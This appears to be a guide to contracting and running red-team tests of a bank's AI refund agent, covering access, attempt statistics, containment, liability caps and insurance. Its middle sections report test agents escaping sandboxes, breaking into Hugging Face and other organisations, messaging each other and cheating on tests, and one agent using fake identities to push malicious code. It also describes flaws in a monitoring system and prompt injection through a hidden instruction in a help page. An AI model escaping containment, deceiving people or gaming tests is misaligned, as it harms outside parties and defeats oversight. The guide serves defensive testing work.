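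Logs record what the agent did as well as what it wrote. If the bank's agent says it can't pay a refund but sends the payment request anyway, a tester who sees only the reply will record a pass. The agent's system instructions help explain its refusals. If the agent refuses only because of one line in those instructions, the bank should know that before an engineer rewrites them.

Testing with safeguards removed shows what a model could do if its protections failed. The bank can switch off its own message filter, but only Anthropic could supply a version of Claude that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. Running the same attacks with the bank's filter on and off would show how much the filter contributes. The report must give the two success rates separately, because they can differ greatly. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes a test of how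 readily a model attacks computer infrastructure during a hacking exercise. Adding the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT service could reduce that tendency more than 100-fold.

Access to internals lets a tester see the calculations inside a model, including the probability it assigns to each possible next word. With those probabilities, a tester can estimate how likely a rare answer is without waiting for it to appear. Internals can also reveal behaviour that a tester would miss by only exchanging messages with the model, but they could help someone copy it, so providers guard them closely. The bank doesn't have this access to give, and testers don't need it to find out whether the bank's agent pays forbidden refunds.

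Finally, a tester can learn where to look from staff and documents. Someone in the payments team may know that small refunds skip a check, even though nobody wrote it down.

### Access levels and the EU Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access, which may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. The Code doesn't specify what each involves. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels to match.

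| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Term in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, including to versions with fewer safeguards; the model's written reasoning | System instructions, tools, sensitive topics in the training data, how the safeguards work and perform | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| AL2 | Also fine-tuning, word probabilities and the safety filters' responses | Also tool settings and the developer's evaluation methods | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
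| AL3 | Also full access to internal calculations and safety filters | Also details of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

The match is the researchers' interpretation, and they caution that following best practice may not be enough to comply with the Code. Actual access has often fallen short of even the lowest level. For example, outside evaluators had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. As of January 2026, the researchers knew of no outside evaluator who had tried AL3's full access to internals on a closed commercial model.

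The Code is for companies that develop general-purpose models, so it doesn't bind the bank. The levels can still help the parties describe what they want, but the contract should list each item rather than just say "AL1". Despite its black-box label, AL1 includes versions of the model that only the developer can supply, as well as fairly detailed information about safeguards.

The time requirement is easier to apply to the bank's test, which happens to last 20 working days, from 3 to 28 May. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack time to design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that failed. If the bank cut its test to two weeks to save money, it would probably lose the custom attacks first and keep the packaged prompts.

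### What METR found from inside Anthropic

In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published the results of a test in which one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents working inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first embedded assessment of a leading developer's internal systems. In an embedded assessment, outsiders get access similar to an employee's.

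The tester found several previously unidentified vulnerabilities. METR described one as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, which suggests that finding some of them required inside access. The pilot can't show how many did, because it involved one person and only part of one company's monitoring, and no second tester searched for the same flaws from outside.

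Charnock and colleagues offer an explanation that applies to other companies. Vulnerabilities can arise where one system passes work to another, so a tester who examines each part separately may miss them. At the bank, the agent might enforce its refund limit in dollars while the refund system reads the same number as euros, even though each part works as its engineers intended.

Inside access takes staff time and exposes confidential information. The parties must also agree separately on what the evaluator may publish. Clients can limit the exposure by providing company laptops, setting accounts to expire automatically and granting only the access the task requires. They can also appoint one employee to handle the evaluator's requests. Most commercial tests need much less access than METR had. For the bank, a demonstration of the refund process and an hour with each team that runs a connected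 system may be enough.

### Testing the live system or a copy

A client can let the tester attack either its production system, which customers use or will use, or a staging copy built for testing. The production system has the real settings, limits and connections. A copy is only as realistic as the client makes it, and it becomes less accurate each time someone changes the original. Charnock and colleagues cite these possible differences as a reason to examine a developer's live systems, since outsiders may struggle to verify that a copy matches them.

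Mistakes in production can affect real people, like the customer whose record the agent revealed on 11 May. A copy that holds only invented records avoids that risk. Attacks on production can also set off alerts and interrupt other work, although the client can label the tester's traffic so that staff can filter those alerts.

A copy of the production system costs money to build and maintain, but the client can keep it unchanged during testing. If engineers update the production agent partway through testing, the tester can't simply combine the results from before and after the update, because they come from different agents. The tester can also restore the copy's records and memory to a saved state after every run. In production, nobody can unsend an email, and recovering a settled payment may need the recipient's cooperation.

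The bank can use both by running most of the test in a copy, then repeating in production, with test accounts, every attack that worked and a sample of those that failed. Before the test, the bank's engineers should sign a list of every known difference between the two systems. If an attack works only in the copy, the tester can look for the reason in that list first.

### How an OpenAI test reached Hugging Face

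A copy of the system protects outsiders only if the agent can't get out of it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several of its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that it had reduced safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities. The models worked in sandboxes with no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal service. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service, used it to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

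Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used four accounts on four other services. OpenAI concluded that the agents were trying to cheat on the test.

OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand, but it wasn't running its monitors on these evaluations. It later found that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. In late May, one of its teams had noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled an outage in early July didn't know how significant that behavior was, so OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself before 20 July, when OpenAI connected it to the test.

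Hugging Face wasn't a target, and nobody had asked for its consent. Leaving a company off the target list restrains human testers but doesn't block an agent's access to that company's systems. The scope should therefore also list which systems the agent could reach if containment failed, who would warn their owners, and who can cut the connection.

#### Misunderstandings with outside testers

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests in an environment run by Irregular, an outside evaluation firm. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because the two companies had misunderstood each other about the set-up.

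The earliest of these incidents happened in April, but Anthropic didn't find any of them until late July. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a larger review later raised the count to four, all in the same partner's tests. One case from January went unnoticed until August.

Staff at the UK's AISI had deliberately given agents internet access to let them download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent created fake identities and tried to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. Its security team stopped the runs within an hour of an alert about unusual traffic, but AISI had no monitor designed to watch the test itself.

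All these cases involved hacking exercises with reduced safeguards, so they are weak evidence of how often a customer-service agent would break out. The tester's own tools may be the greater risk, because an AI agent attacking the bank for the tester would have instructions to break in and keep trying, perhaps with safeguards relaxed under Anthropic's verification programme.

#### Containing the test

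After these incidents, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to adopt a set of practices, which it describes in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). They don't apply to customers using its ordinary safeguarded models, but several would cost the bank's tester little:

- Block every outside connection except the ones the test needs, and check the block before each evaluation.
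- Have the attacking model try to escape first, under close human supervision and without internet access.
- Confirm that each task is possible. At OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board came from 198 that none of its models had ever solved.
- Give the attacking agent its limits as instructions, such as "Do not contact any other system", rather than as claims that may be false, such as "You have no internet access".
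- Run a monitor that can end a run and alert a person.

Someone must be on duty to respond to the monitor's alerts. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity for its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The tester and the bank should also agree in writing who seals the environment and who checks it. In the Irregular case, either company could have found the open connection by testing for it.

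### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI brought in two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how access affected their findings.

OpenAI chose the dates under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with the investigators on seven questions. The investigation did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate. The investigators couldn't query the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it, and they had to ask OpenAI for data from its infrastructure rather than look for themselves.

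They originally had two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all, after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They didn't receive a fuller set until the third visit, when the total rose to about 1,300. OpenAI also raised their limit for analysing the data with its models from 40 million to 400 million tokens (pieces of text) a minute.

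The investigators revised the report substantially with each later visit. On the third visit, they learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken to be a stage in one of the agents' projects, was an agent's name. They still had to leave much of the reading to AI agents with worse judgement than human researchers. OpenAI deserves credit for widening the access, but with only the original two days, the report would have been weaker and readers could not have known what was missing.

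The investigators also checked whether their transcripts were complete. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. The results suggested that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. The bank's tester can do the same by picking 100 random entries from the refund system's log and looking for the matching requests in the agent's log. If some are missing, the tester can't use the agent's log to show that no forbidden refund occurred.

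### How many attempts the bank needs

The 300 runs in the bank's purpose statement could easily miss a refund attack that works once in 200 attempts.

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a flaw that works once in 200 attempts, *p* is 0.005, and the chance reaches 95% at 598 attempts. Dividing 3 by *p* gives a quick estimate of the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance, in this case 600.

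Suppose the bank offers a quota of 20 attempts a day for each attack. Over 20 working days, that makes 400 attempts.

| Attempts | Chance of seeing a 1-in-200 flaw | 95% upper bound on the success rate if every attempt fails |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 63% | 1.5% |
| 300 | 78% | 1.0% |
| 400 | 87% | 0.75% |
| 598 | 95% | 0.5% |

The last column shows what a clean result would rule out. If the true success rate were 0.75%, the tester would have only about a 5% chance of seeing no successes in 400 attempts. After a clean result, the bank could therefore be fairly confident that the rate was below 0.75%, but it couldn't rule out a flaw that works once in 200 attempts. The table also shows that if the accounts arrive a week late, the tester loses 100 attempts and the chance of seeing that flaw falls from 87% to 78%.

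At 20 a day, 598 attempts would take 30 working days, but the permissions run out after 20 working days. Raising the quota to 30 a day would leave enough time for one attack. Doing the same for all 12 would take 7,200 conversations, more than the 6,000 in the bank's request to Anthropic. If four of the 12 attacks target refunds, the tester can run those 600 times each and the other eight 300 times each. That uses 4,800 conversations and leaves 1,200 for attacks the tester chooses.

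#### When attempts aren't independent

These figures are too optimistic if the attempts resemble or affect one another. Suppose one wording in 200 always gets a refund and the others never do. If the tester tries 400 different wordings, the chance of finding one that works is still about 87%. If the tester tries 20 wordings 20 times each, the chance falls to about 10%, because repeating a wording always gives the same result.

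Most cases fall between these extremes. Statisticians estimate how many independent attempts a set is equivalent to by dividing *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of attempts in each group and *r* is the correlation within a group. With 400 attempts in groups of 20 and a correlation of 0.1, the set is equivalent to about 138 independent attempts, and the chance of seeing the flaw falls to about 50%.

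Earlier runs can also affect later ones. In AISI's test, one agent left instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. At the bank, a fraud system might lock a test account after ten strange requests, so every later attempt fails for a reason unrelated to the agent. The tester can reduce these problems by varying the wording, restoring the copy after each run and recording why each attempt failed. The tester can also plant a known flaw in the copy to confirm that the scoring catches it.

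An average can also mislead when the risk is concentrated in a few cases. Anthropic linked its three incidents to six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. But four of the six came from a single scenario, in which the fictional target shared its name with a real website, so the risk in that scenario was much higher than the average. For the same reason, the bank's report should give each attack's success rate separately for each wording.

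### The bank's access schedule

The parties can attach a schedule like this one to the statement of work.

| Item | What the bank provides | When |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | A staging copy with invented records, a test version of the refund system and a mail trap, plus the signed list of differences from production | 26 April |
| Accounts | A separate login for each tester and 40 invented customer accounts | 26 April |
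| Frozen version | Version 4.2 of the agent, with the exact model version, instructions and filters recorded; no changes without telling the tester first | 26 April to 28 May |
| Tools | A list of the agent's tools and their limits, and a switch for the bank's filter that works only in the copy | 26 April |
| Quotas | 300 conversations a day: 30 for each of the four refund attacks, 15 for each of the other eight, and 60 of the tester's choice; unused quota carries over | From 3 May |
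| Logs | Every message, tool call and refund request, available within an hour | From 3 May |
| Contacts | An engineer who answers access problems within two hours, and someone who can shut down the copy at any time | From 3 May |
| Production check | Test accounts on the live version, with staff watching | 26 and 27 May |

On 28 April, the tester should log in to every account, send one harmless message from each and check that it appears in the logs. No attacks take place before 3 May, when the authorisation letter takes effect, so the bank has three working days to fix any passwords that don't work or logs that are missing.

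The schedule also needs to set out what happens if the bank is late:

> If the bank delivers an item late, the test leader will tell the bank that day which tests are on hold because of it. The bank may raise the quota, extend the test by a working day for each day lost, or agree with the tester which tests to drop. The bank will pay up to $6,000 a working day for idle staff whom the tester can't reassign. The report will give the planned and actual number of attempts for each attack and explain any shortfall. The bank will not reject the tester's work because of a shortfall caused by late access.

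The $6,000 is the $120,000 fee divided by 20 working days. A higher quota can make up for lost automated runs, but not for the time a person needs to invent new attacks. An extension works only if every permission covers it, so the bank should ask Anthropic, AWS and the refund supplier at the outset for permission until 11 June, and date its own letter to match. Testing until then would still leave more than two weeks for fixes and a retest before the decision on 30 June. If the bank hasn't provided working access by mid-May, the tester should consider suspending the engagement.

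## Liability limits, indemnities and insurance

The bank pays the tester up to $6,000 a day if it hands over a login late, but the two sides can't set a daily rate for an accident. A hidden instruction that reaches the wrong system could cost the bank many times the $120,000 fee, and customers and suppliers may also have claims. The contract divides these costs between the bank and the tester, and the tester buys insurance to cover its share.

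### How the clauses fit together

Suppose the tester makes a mistake and the bank loses money. A lawyer working out what the tester owes would usually ask four questions:

1. Did the tester break a promise? The contract normally includes a warranty, such as a promise to work with reasonable skill and care. If the tester kept its promises, the bank usually has no claim, however much it lost.
2. Can the bank recover this kind of loss? Most contracts exclude indirect loss, and many exclude lost profits too.
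3. Does a carve-out lift the cap? Common carve-outs cover fraud and leaks of confidential information.
4. If no carve-out applies, how much of the loss fits under the cap?

English courts generally treat a loss as indirect only if it came from special circumstances that both sides knew about. Profit that any bank would lose while its refund system was down may therefore be a direct loss, which the bank can recover unless the contract excludes lost profits by name. US courts draw the line in different places. A contract is safer if it lists the losses the test could cause, such as wrongly paid refunds and the cost of contacting customers, and states whether the tester must pay for each.

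An indemnity gives the bank another way to claim against the tester, with its own trigger that may not require the tester to have done anything wrong. If the contract also excludes indemnities from the cap, the tester must pay the full cost of every claim that meets the trigger. With a $120,000 cap and an uncapped indemnity for third-party claims, the tester would owe $900,000 if customers won that amount from the bank. The cap would limit only what the tester owed for the bank's own losses.

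In *A Guide to AI Risk Management and Insurance for Modern Companies*, Gardner and Rubin warn AI vendors about indemnities for any claim "arising out of" or "relating to" the use of their tools. Such wording can make the vendor cover losses from whatever its customers do with the tools. It is just as risky for a tester, because a customer's complaint about the agent a year after the test might "relate to" the test. A trigger such as "claims caused by the tester's breach of the rules of engagement" is much narrower.

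A liability cap binds only the parties to the contract, so it does not limit a claim that one of the bank's customers has directly against the tester. The tester can ask the bank to cover anything it must pay outsiders above the cap.

### Limits that courts may refuse to enforce

Even a cap that both sides have signed can fail in court, for reasons that vary by country.

In England, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 prevents a business from limiting its liability for death or injury caused by negligence. If the business limits liability for other negligence, or relies on its own standard terms, it must show that the limit was reasonable when the parties made the contract. Courts consider the business's resources and whether it could have bought insurance. In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), the Court of Appeal upheld a ruling that a £100,000 cap was unreasonable for a software supplier that had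 £50 million of insurance. But in *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), the same court enforced a cap equal to the contract price, because two experienced businesses had negotiated on equal terms. The reasonableness test doesn't apply if English law governs the contract only because the parties chose it, as might happen if a New York bank hired a New York tester under English law.

US states usually enforce liability caps between businesses but make exceptions for serious wrongdoing. In *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), New York's highest court held that a company can't use an exclusion or a nominal cap to avoid paying for gross negligence. The defendant monitored fire alarms, so, like a red-team tester, it was paid to notice danger. California law forbids contracts that excuse fraud or wilful injury. In 2025 the state's Supreme Court held that this also rules out caps on damages for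 wilful injury, although parties may still cap damages for ordinary breach of contract. Delaware courts are especially reluctant to rewrite a deal between businesses, but they won't protect a party that lied in the contract itself.

Germany is much stricter about standard terms. No one can exclude liability for intentional harm in advance. In standard terms, courts also reject limits on liability for gross negligence, even between businesses, and they restrict limits for ordinary negligence if the firm broke one of its central duties. If a standard clause limits liability too much, a German court generally strikes it out instead of narrowing it, so the firm may end up with no cap. Courts give more leeway to clauses the parties genuinely negotiated. A tester who sends American standard terms to a German client could have less protection than one who negotiates a higher cap and keeps a record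 of the discussion.

### A red-teaming agreement, clause by clause

Superagent sells automated attacks on clients' AI agents. Its standard agreement (Superagent, 2026), in force since 26 January 2026, covers black-box tests of live systems. A client can accept it by using the service.

#### Permission from third parties

The client warrants that it is authorised to offer its agent for testing and that the test doesn't violate any third-party agreement or terms of service. If the bank signed before Anthropic had approved its request, the first jailbreak would probably break this promise. The bank would also have to cover claims against Superagent that the test broke someone else's terms. Rapid7, a larger security company, has its customers make a narrower promise, that the owner of the systems has authorised the work.

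The tester asks for the broader warranty because it can't read all of the client's contracts. But a client may not know which techniques the tester will use, or that its model provider calls one of them a jailbreak. The tester should describe the techniques before asking the client to promise that they are allowed.

#### Side effects on live systems

The agreement states that testing may increase the client's supplier costs, trigger rate limits and alerts, distort performance figures and make the client's systems behave unexpectedly. The client is "solely responsible" for all of this. Unexpected behaviour could include a wrongful refund.

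A client can reasonably object to a clause that makes it responsible for every effect of the testing, because it doesn't choose the attacks. The clause has no exception for attacks that are careless or that continue after the client asks the tester to stop. The client does control the agent's permissions, so it should bear some responsibility, but it is fairer to limit this to effects the tester described beforehand.

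Sensitive data raises a similar problem. Under the contract, the client must not allow its agent to return information about people's health, religion, politics or other matters that EU law specially protects. If the agent does, the client bears full liability and must indemnify the tester. But a red team is supposed to test whether an agent leaks such data, so the client would be breaking the contract whenever the test found a leak. A client should either ask for this clause to exclude leaks caused by the tester's own attacks or give the agent only invented records.

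#### No guarantee of completeness

Superagent promises that its service will substantially match its documentation. It doesn't promise to find every weakness, and warns that the service may miss some or raise false alarms. Its findings are not professional opinions and don't certify compliance with any law or standard.

No tester can honestly promise to find everything, but a client should ask for a promise to run the agreed attacks competently. The bank's acceptance criteria, for example, require 300 runs of each attack and human checks of every serious finding.

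#### The cap and its exceptions

The agreement limits each side's total liability to the greater of $500 or the amount the client paid or owed in the 12 months before the claim. Neither side is liable for indirect losses, which include lost profits, lost data and breaches that result from undetected flaws.

The 12-month period matters most when a client buys only one test. Suppose the bank bought a single test on these terms for $120,000, paid in May 2027. If criminals exploited a flaw the testers had missed in July 2028, the bank would have paid nothing in the previous 12 months, so the cap would be $500. A client can prevent this by tying the cap to the fee for the test in dispute.

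Neither the cap nor the exclusion of indirect loss applies to four things:

- the indemnities
- breaches of confidentiality
- the client's duty to pay its fees
- violations of the other side's intellectual property rights

The confidentiality exception is valuable to the client. Test transcripts and reports count as the client's confidential information, so the tester's liability for wrongfully disclosing them would be unlimited.

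#### The indemnities

The liability cap applies to both sides but does not cover indemnities. This exception mostly favours the tester, because the client's indemnity is much broader. The client must cover third-party claims arising from its data, its agent, its decisions based on the report or its breach of the warranties, including claims that the test damaged someone else's system. The tester covers only claims that its service infringes intellectual property.

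For example, if the tester's software attacked a supplier by mistake and the supplier sued Superagent, the bank might have to pay the whole claim. The bank could argue that it never agreed to pay for the tester's own negligence, since Delaware courts expect very clear wording before they shift that cost. Adding the words "except to the extent that the tester caused the loss" before signing would be cheaper than arguing the point later.

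### How established security firms' terms compare

CrowdStrike's standard terms cover penetration tests as well as its software. The company warrants that it will work professionally and to industry standards, but the client must report any problem within 30 days after the work ends. The company can then choose to redo the work or refund the relevant part of the fee, and the client has no other remedy for a breach of that warranty. If the bank's test ended on 28 May under these terms, the bank would have until 27 June to report a problem, three days before it decides whether to launch.

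The UK terms of NCC Group (2022), a British security firm, cap its liability at £1 million for personal data and £500,000 for confidential information about the client's customers. For most other losses, the cap is 150% of the fees paid by the date the liability arose. If the bank had paid the full $120,000 by then, the cap would be $180,000, but if it had paid only half, the cap would be $90,000. Total liability under the contract is capped at £2 million, except for death, injury, fraud and other liabilities that the law doesn't allow a firm to limit.

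| Terms | Tester's general cap | Treatment of indemnities | Leaks of confidential information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superagent | 12 months' fees or $500, whichever is greater | Outside the cap | Outside the cap |
| CrowdStrike | Fees for the service in dispute | Its intellectual property indemnity is outside the cap | Inside the cap |
| NCC Group (2022) | 150% of fees paid, with higher limits for some losses | Inside the cap | Inside a separate limit |

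Clients of established firms may still give a broad indemnity. NCC Group's (2024) terms for ordinary security tests make the client cover third-party claims and the firm's own losses from the test, except those that result directly from the firm's breach of the agreement. NCC Group (2026) uses the same indemnity for continuous testing and adds that the firm isn't liable for disruption or lost data during the service. In both sets of terms, the firm tells clients to make backups. The exception for the firm's own breach makes this indemnity fairer than Superagent's, but if an attack passes through several systems, the parties could dispute whether a loss resulted "directly" from the breach.

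Contracts also don't always make clear whether a cap limits the client's indemnity. NCC Group's *Short Form Terms and Conditions for the Supply of Consultancy Services* (2025), for Australian clients, cap each side's total liability at the greater of 150% of the fees or A$100,000. If the parties add a testing module that makes the client pay "in full", they could later disagree about which clause applies. A sentence stating whether the cap includes indemnities would settle that question.

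#### The client's objections and the tester's reasons

Clients complain that a cap equal to the fee leaves the tester with little to lose, even though it chooses the attacks and supervises the people who run them. At worst, the tester has to refund its fee, which does little for a client whose customers are suing it.

AI vendors' contracts often protect the vendor better than the customer. Mack reports in *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* that 88% of the AI vendors in a sample of contracts capped their own liability, while 38% capped the customer's. The sample covers AI vendors generally, so the figures for testing firms may differ.

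Testers reply that a small fee can't cover a bank's largest possible loss. One security-testing contract, published by the City of South Bend in Indiana, states that the price reflects the limit on liability. Some of the techniques would otherwise be unauthorised access, so the client also consents to the intrusion and waives claims, provided the tester keeps to the agreement. Clients can limit their losses by making backups and setting limits on payments, which testers usually can't do for them. If a criminal later uses a flaw that the tester missed, the loss depends on how much the flaw exposed and how quickly the client noticed the theft.

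This last argument justifies a low cap for missed flaws, but not for damage that the tester causes by breaking the rules of engagement, because the tester is best placed to prevent that damage. Separate limits for the two kinds of loss would answer most objections on both sides.

Large buyers don't always get a high liability cap. A UK public contract on Contracts Finder, the government's procurement site, limits liability to 125% of the charges, compared with 150% in the supplier's standard UK terms. The contract also requires the supplier to hold professional indemnity insurance.

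### Lawsuits over missed weaknesses

Affinity Gaming, which owned 11 casinos, learned in October 2013 that thieves had taken customers' card data. It hired the security firm Trustwave from its insurer's shortlist. Trustwave finished its work in January 2014, but in April the accounting firm Ernst & Young told Affinity that its systems were still infected. *Trustwave Must Face Casino Co.'s Fraud Claims in Breach Row* (Trader, 2016) reports that Affinity sued, alleging that Trustwave had lied about its investigation and about removing the threat.

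In September 2016 a federal judge in Nevada let Affinity's claims against Trustwave for breach of contract and fraud go ahead. She dismissed the claims for gross negligence and negligent misrepresentation, but allowed Affinity to rewrite them. The ruling decided only that Affinity had alleged enough to continue, not that Trustwave did poor work. Law360's *Affinity Gaming v. Trustwave Holdings Inc* lists no later decision.

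The fraud claims should worry a testing firm most, because courts are least willing to enforce a liability cap against fraud. Affinity alleged that Trustwave had misrepresented its skills and experience. A salesperson who describes a packaged set of prompts as a complete test can expose the firm to a claim that its lawyers thought they had limited.

#### Claims brought by the client's insurer

The client's insurer may sue even if the client doesn't want to. An insurer that pays for a loss can usually take over the client's claim against whoever caused it, which lawyers call subrogation. *Trustwave Must Face Some Insurer Claims Over Data Breach* (Salvatore, 2016) reports on a suit against Trustwave by part of the insurer AIG over a breach at Euronet, a payment company. The judge dismissed the claims based on implied warranties and let others proceed.

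A larger dispute arose after criminals stole more than 88 million card numbers from Heartland Payment Systems in 2008. Two insurers paid Heartland $30 million and tried to recover it from Trustwave, which had scanned Heartland's network for weaknesses. The attackers first got in through a payroll application that the scans left out because Heartland was supposed to keep that part of the network separate from its payment systems. The insurers blamed Trustwave for the scans' limited scope. Trustwave answered that a scan might have missed the flaw anyway, and that Heartland hadn't fully disclosed an earlier attack.

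Heartland had three contracts with Trustwave companies, each with different terms, and the insurers and Trustwave disagreed about which one covered the scans. The 2007 contract included both an indemnity for breach of warranty and a liability cap equal to the fees. In March 2024, a Delaware judge found it unclear how the cap and the indemnity worked together and refused to decide the main dispute without a trial, so it was still uncertain whether the cap would hold more than 15 years after the theft. A tester returning to a former client should state in the new contract which older agreements it replaces.

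Such suits may become more common. Law360's *Del. Justices Clear Key Hurdle for Cyber Incident Recovery* quotes a lawyer for insurers as saying that subrogation is increasing in cyber cases. In the case it describes, insurers had paid 97 organisations more than $2.1 million after a ransomware attack on Blackbaud, a software company. An insurer generally takes over the client's claim subject to the same limits, so a valid cap also protects the tester against the insurer.

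### What the tester's insurance covers

Professional indemnity insurance is the main cover for a testing firm. It can pay if the tester negligently damages a client's system or misses a flaw. Cyber insurance mainly covers attacks on the tester's own systems. If someone stole the bank's transcripts from the tester's servers, cyber insurance could pay for the investigation and for notifying the people affected. Many insurers sell technology firms both kinds of cover in one policy.

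The tester pays the first part of each claim, called the retention. The insurer pays the rest up to a limit, which often applies to all claims in a year combined. Legal costs may also count toward that limit. A firm with $2 million of cover could have less available for one client if another has already claimed.

Professional indemnity policies usually cover claims made while the policy is in force, even if the work happened earlier. If the tester cancels its policy in 2028 and the bank claims in 2029, the policy that was in force during the test won't pay. The contract should therefore require the tester to keep its cover for several years. It should also set a minimum amount. Another public contract on Contracts Finder requires at least £1 million of professional indemnity cover for each claim.

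#### Exclusions for contractual promises and unauthorised acts

Many insurance policies exclude liability that the tester has only because it signed a contract. If the tester negligently damages a supplier's system, the supplier may have a claim even without a contract, and the policy can cover it. But if the tester promised to pay for all damage regardless of fault, the insurer may refuse to pay for damage that wasn't the tester's fault. Policies often exclude contractual penalties and fee refunds too.

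Policies also commonly exclude deliberate, criminal or unauthorised acts, which is a problem for a business that breaks into systems on purpose. An insurer might cover an attack that the client had permitted, but refuse if the authorisation letter turned out to be invalid. *Delaware Court Rejects Insurers’ “Related Matter” and Late Notice Arguments* describes a policy that excluded "intentional or knowing wrongful" acts. The insurers argued that this ruled out cover for claims of contributing to copyright infringement, because those claims require knowledge. The court disagreed, partly because the policy didn't define "knowing". A tester might not win such an argument, so it can ask the insurer to add a sentence confirming cover for security tests that the tester reasonably believed the owner had authorised.

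#### AI exclusions

Some insurers have begun to exclude AI-related claims from ordinary policies. In 2025, W. R. Berkley, a US insurer, introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of policy, including errors and omissions insurance. It applies to claims arising from the use, development or deployment of AI, so it could exclude claims arising from almost everything an AI red team does. AIG and Great American also asked US regulators to approve AI exclusions that year.

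Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, followed in January 2026 with optional exclusions for generative AI. The exclusions apply to general liability insurance, which covers injury, property damage and some harms such as defamation. They matter less to a tester than Berkley's because general liability policies often exclude professional work anyway.

Some insurers do cover AI work, and some sell policies specifically for AI failures. But a certificate showing $2 million of cover doesn't normally list the exclusions, so the tester should send its broker the rules of engagement and the proposed indemnity, and ask in writing whether the policy covers attacks on a client's AI agent and whether it covers attacks that the tester's own AI tools carry out. The bank can ask to see the reply.

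#### Insurance under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to financial firms since January 2025. Article 27 requires external testers who carry out threat-led penetration tests to be "duly and fully covered by relevant professional indemnity insurances", including against misconduct and negligence. The Act doesn't set a minimum amount, so the financial firm has to judge whether the cover is enough for the systems being tested.

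The reference to misconduct matters because insurers usually won't pay for a firm's own deliberate wrongdoing. A tester can look for a policy that still protects the firm if an employee acts dishonestly without the managers' knowledge. The four-week test is too short to fall under this rule, but the bank's Dublin branch could still ask for the same cover.

### Who pays when the bank's test goes wrong

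Suppose that on 26 May, during the check on the live system, a tester hides an instruction in a help page and forgets to remove it. Bank staff are using the same agent to clear a backlog of refund requests. Overnight, the agent pays 1,000 wrongful refunds of $200 each and tells thousands of customers that their scheduled payments have been cancelled.

The bank loses $200,000 in refunds that it can't recover and spends $100,000 on the investigation and repairs. The refund supplier and customers who paid their bills twice win another $900,000 from the bank. The bank's losses total $1.2 million.

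The tester has $2 million of insurance with a $50,000 retention. This example assumes the tester was negligent, all the losses are direct, nobody sues the tester directly, and its insurer accepts the claim. It leaves out legal costs and the bank's own insurance to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Contract terms | Tester owes | Tester pays | Tester's insurer pays | Bank bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
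| $120,000 cap on everything | $120,000 | $50,000 | $70,000 | $1,080,000 |
| $1 million cap on everything, including indemnities | $1,000,000 | $50,000 | $950,000 | $200,000 |
| $120,000 cap, plus an uncapped indemnity for third-party claims | $1,020,000 | $50,000 | $970,000 | $180,000 |

In the last row, the tester owes $900,000 under the indemnity and $120,000 towards the bank's own losses. Although it negotiated a cap equal to its fee, its $1.02 million total is $20,000 more than it would owe with the $1 million cap. On Superagent's standard terms, the bank might bear the whole $1.2 million, because those terms make the bank responsible for side effects on live systems.

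If the insurer pays the claim, the tester pays the same $50,000 in every row, so a firm that trusts its insurance might not care which terms it signs. If the insurer refuses the claim, for example because of an AI exclusion, the tester owes the full amount in the second column. A small firm may not have a million dollars, and the bank would then have to recover what it could from an insolvent company.

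The terms also lead to different results for larger claims. If outsiders won $5 million, the tester would still owe $1 million under the second contract, all of it insured apart from the retention. Under the uncapped indemnity, it would owe $5.12 million. The insurer would pay its $2 million limit, and the tester would pay the other $3.12 million.

Fault can change the result even more. Suppose the tester removed the instruction, but the bank's engineers restored it from a backup. Without an indemnity, the tester would probably owe nothing. If the tester had promised to cover "any claim arising from the test", it could owe $900,000, and its insurer could refuse to pay because the debt exists only under the contract. A $1 million cap wouldn't help, since the claim is below it. The tester therefore has to negotiate what triggers the indemnity as well as the cap.

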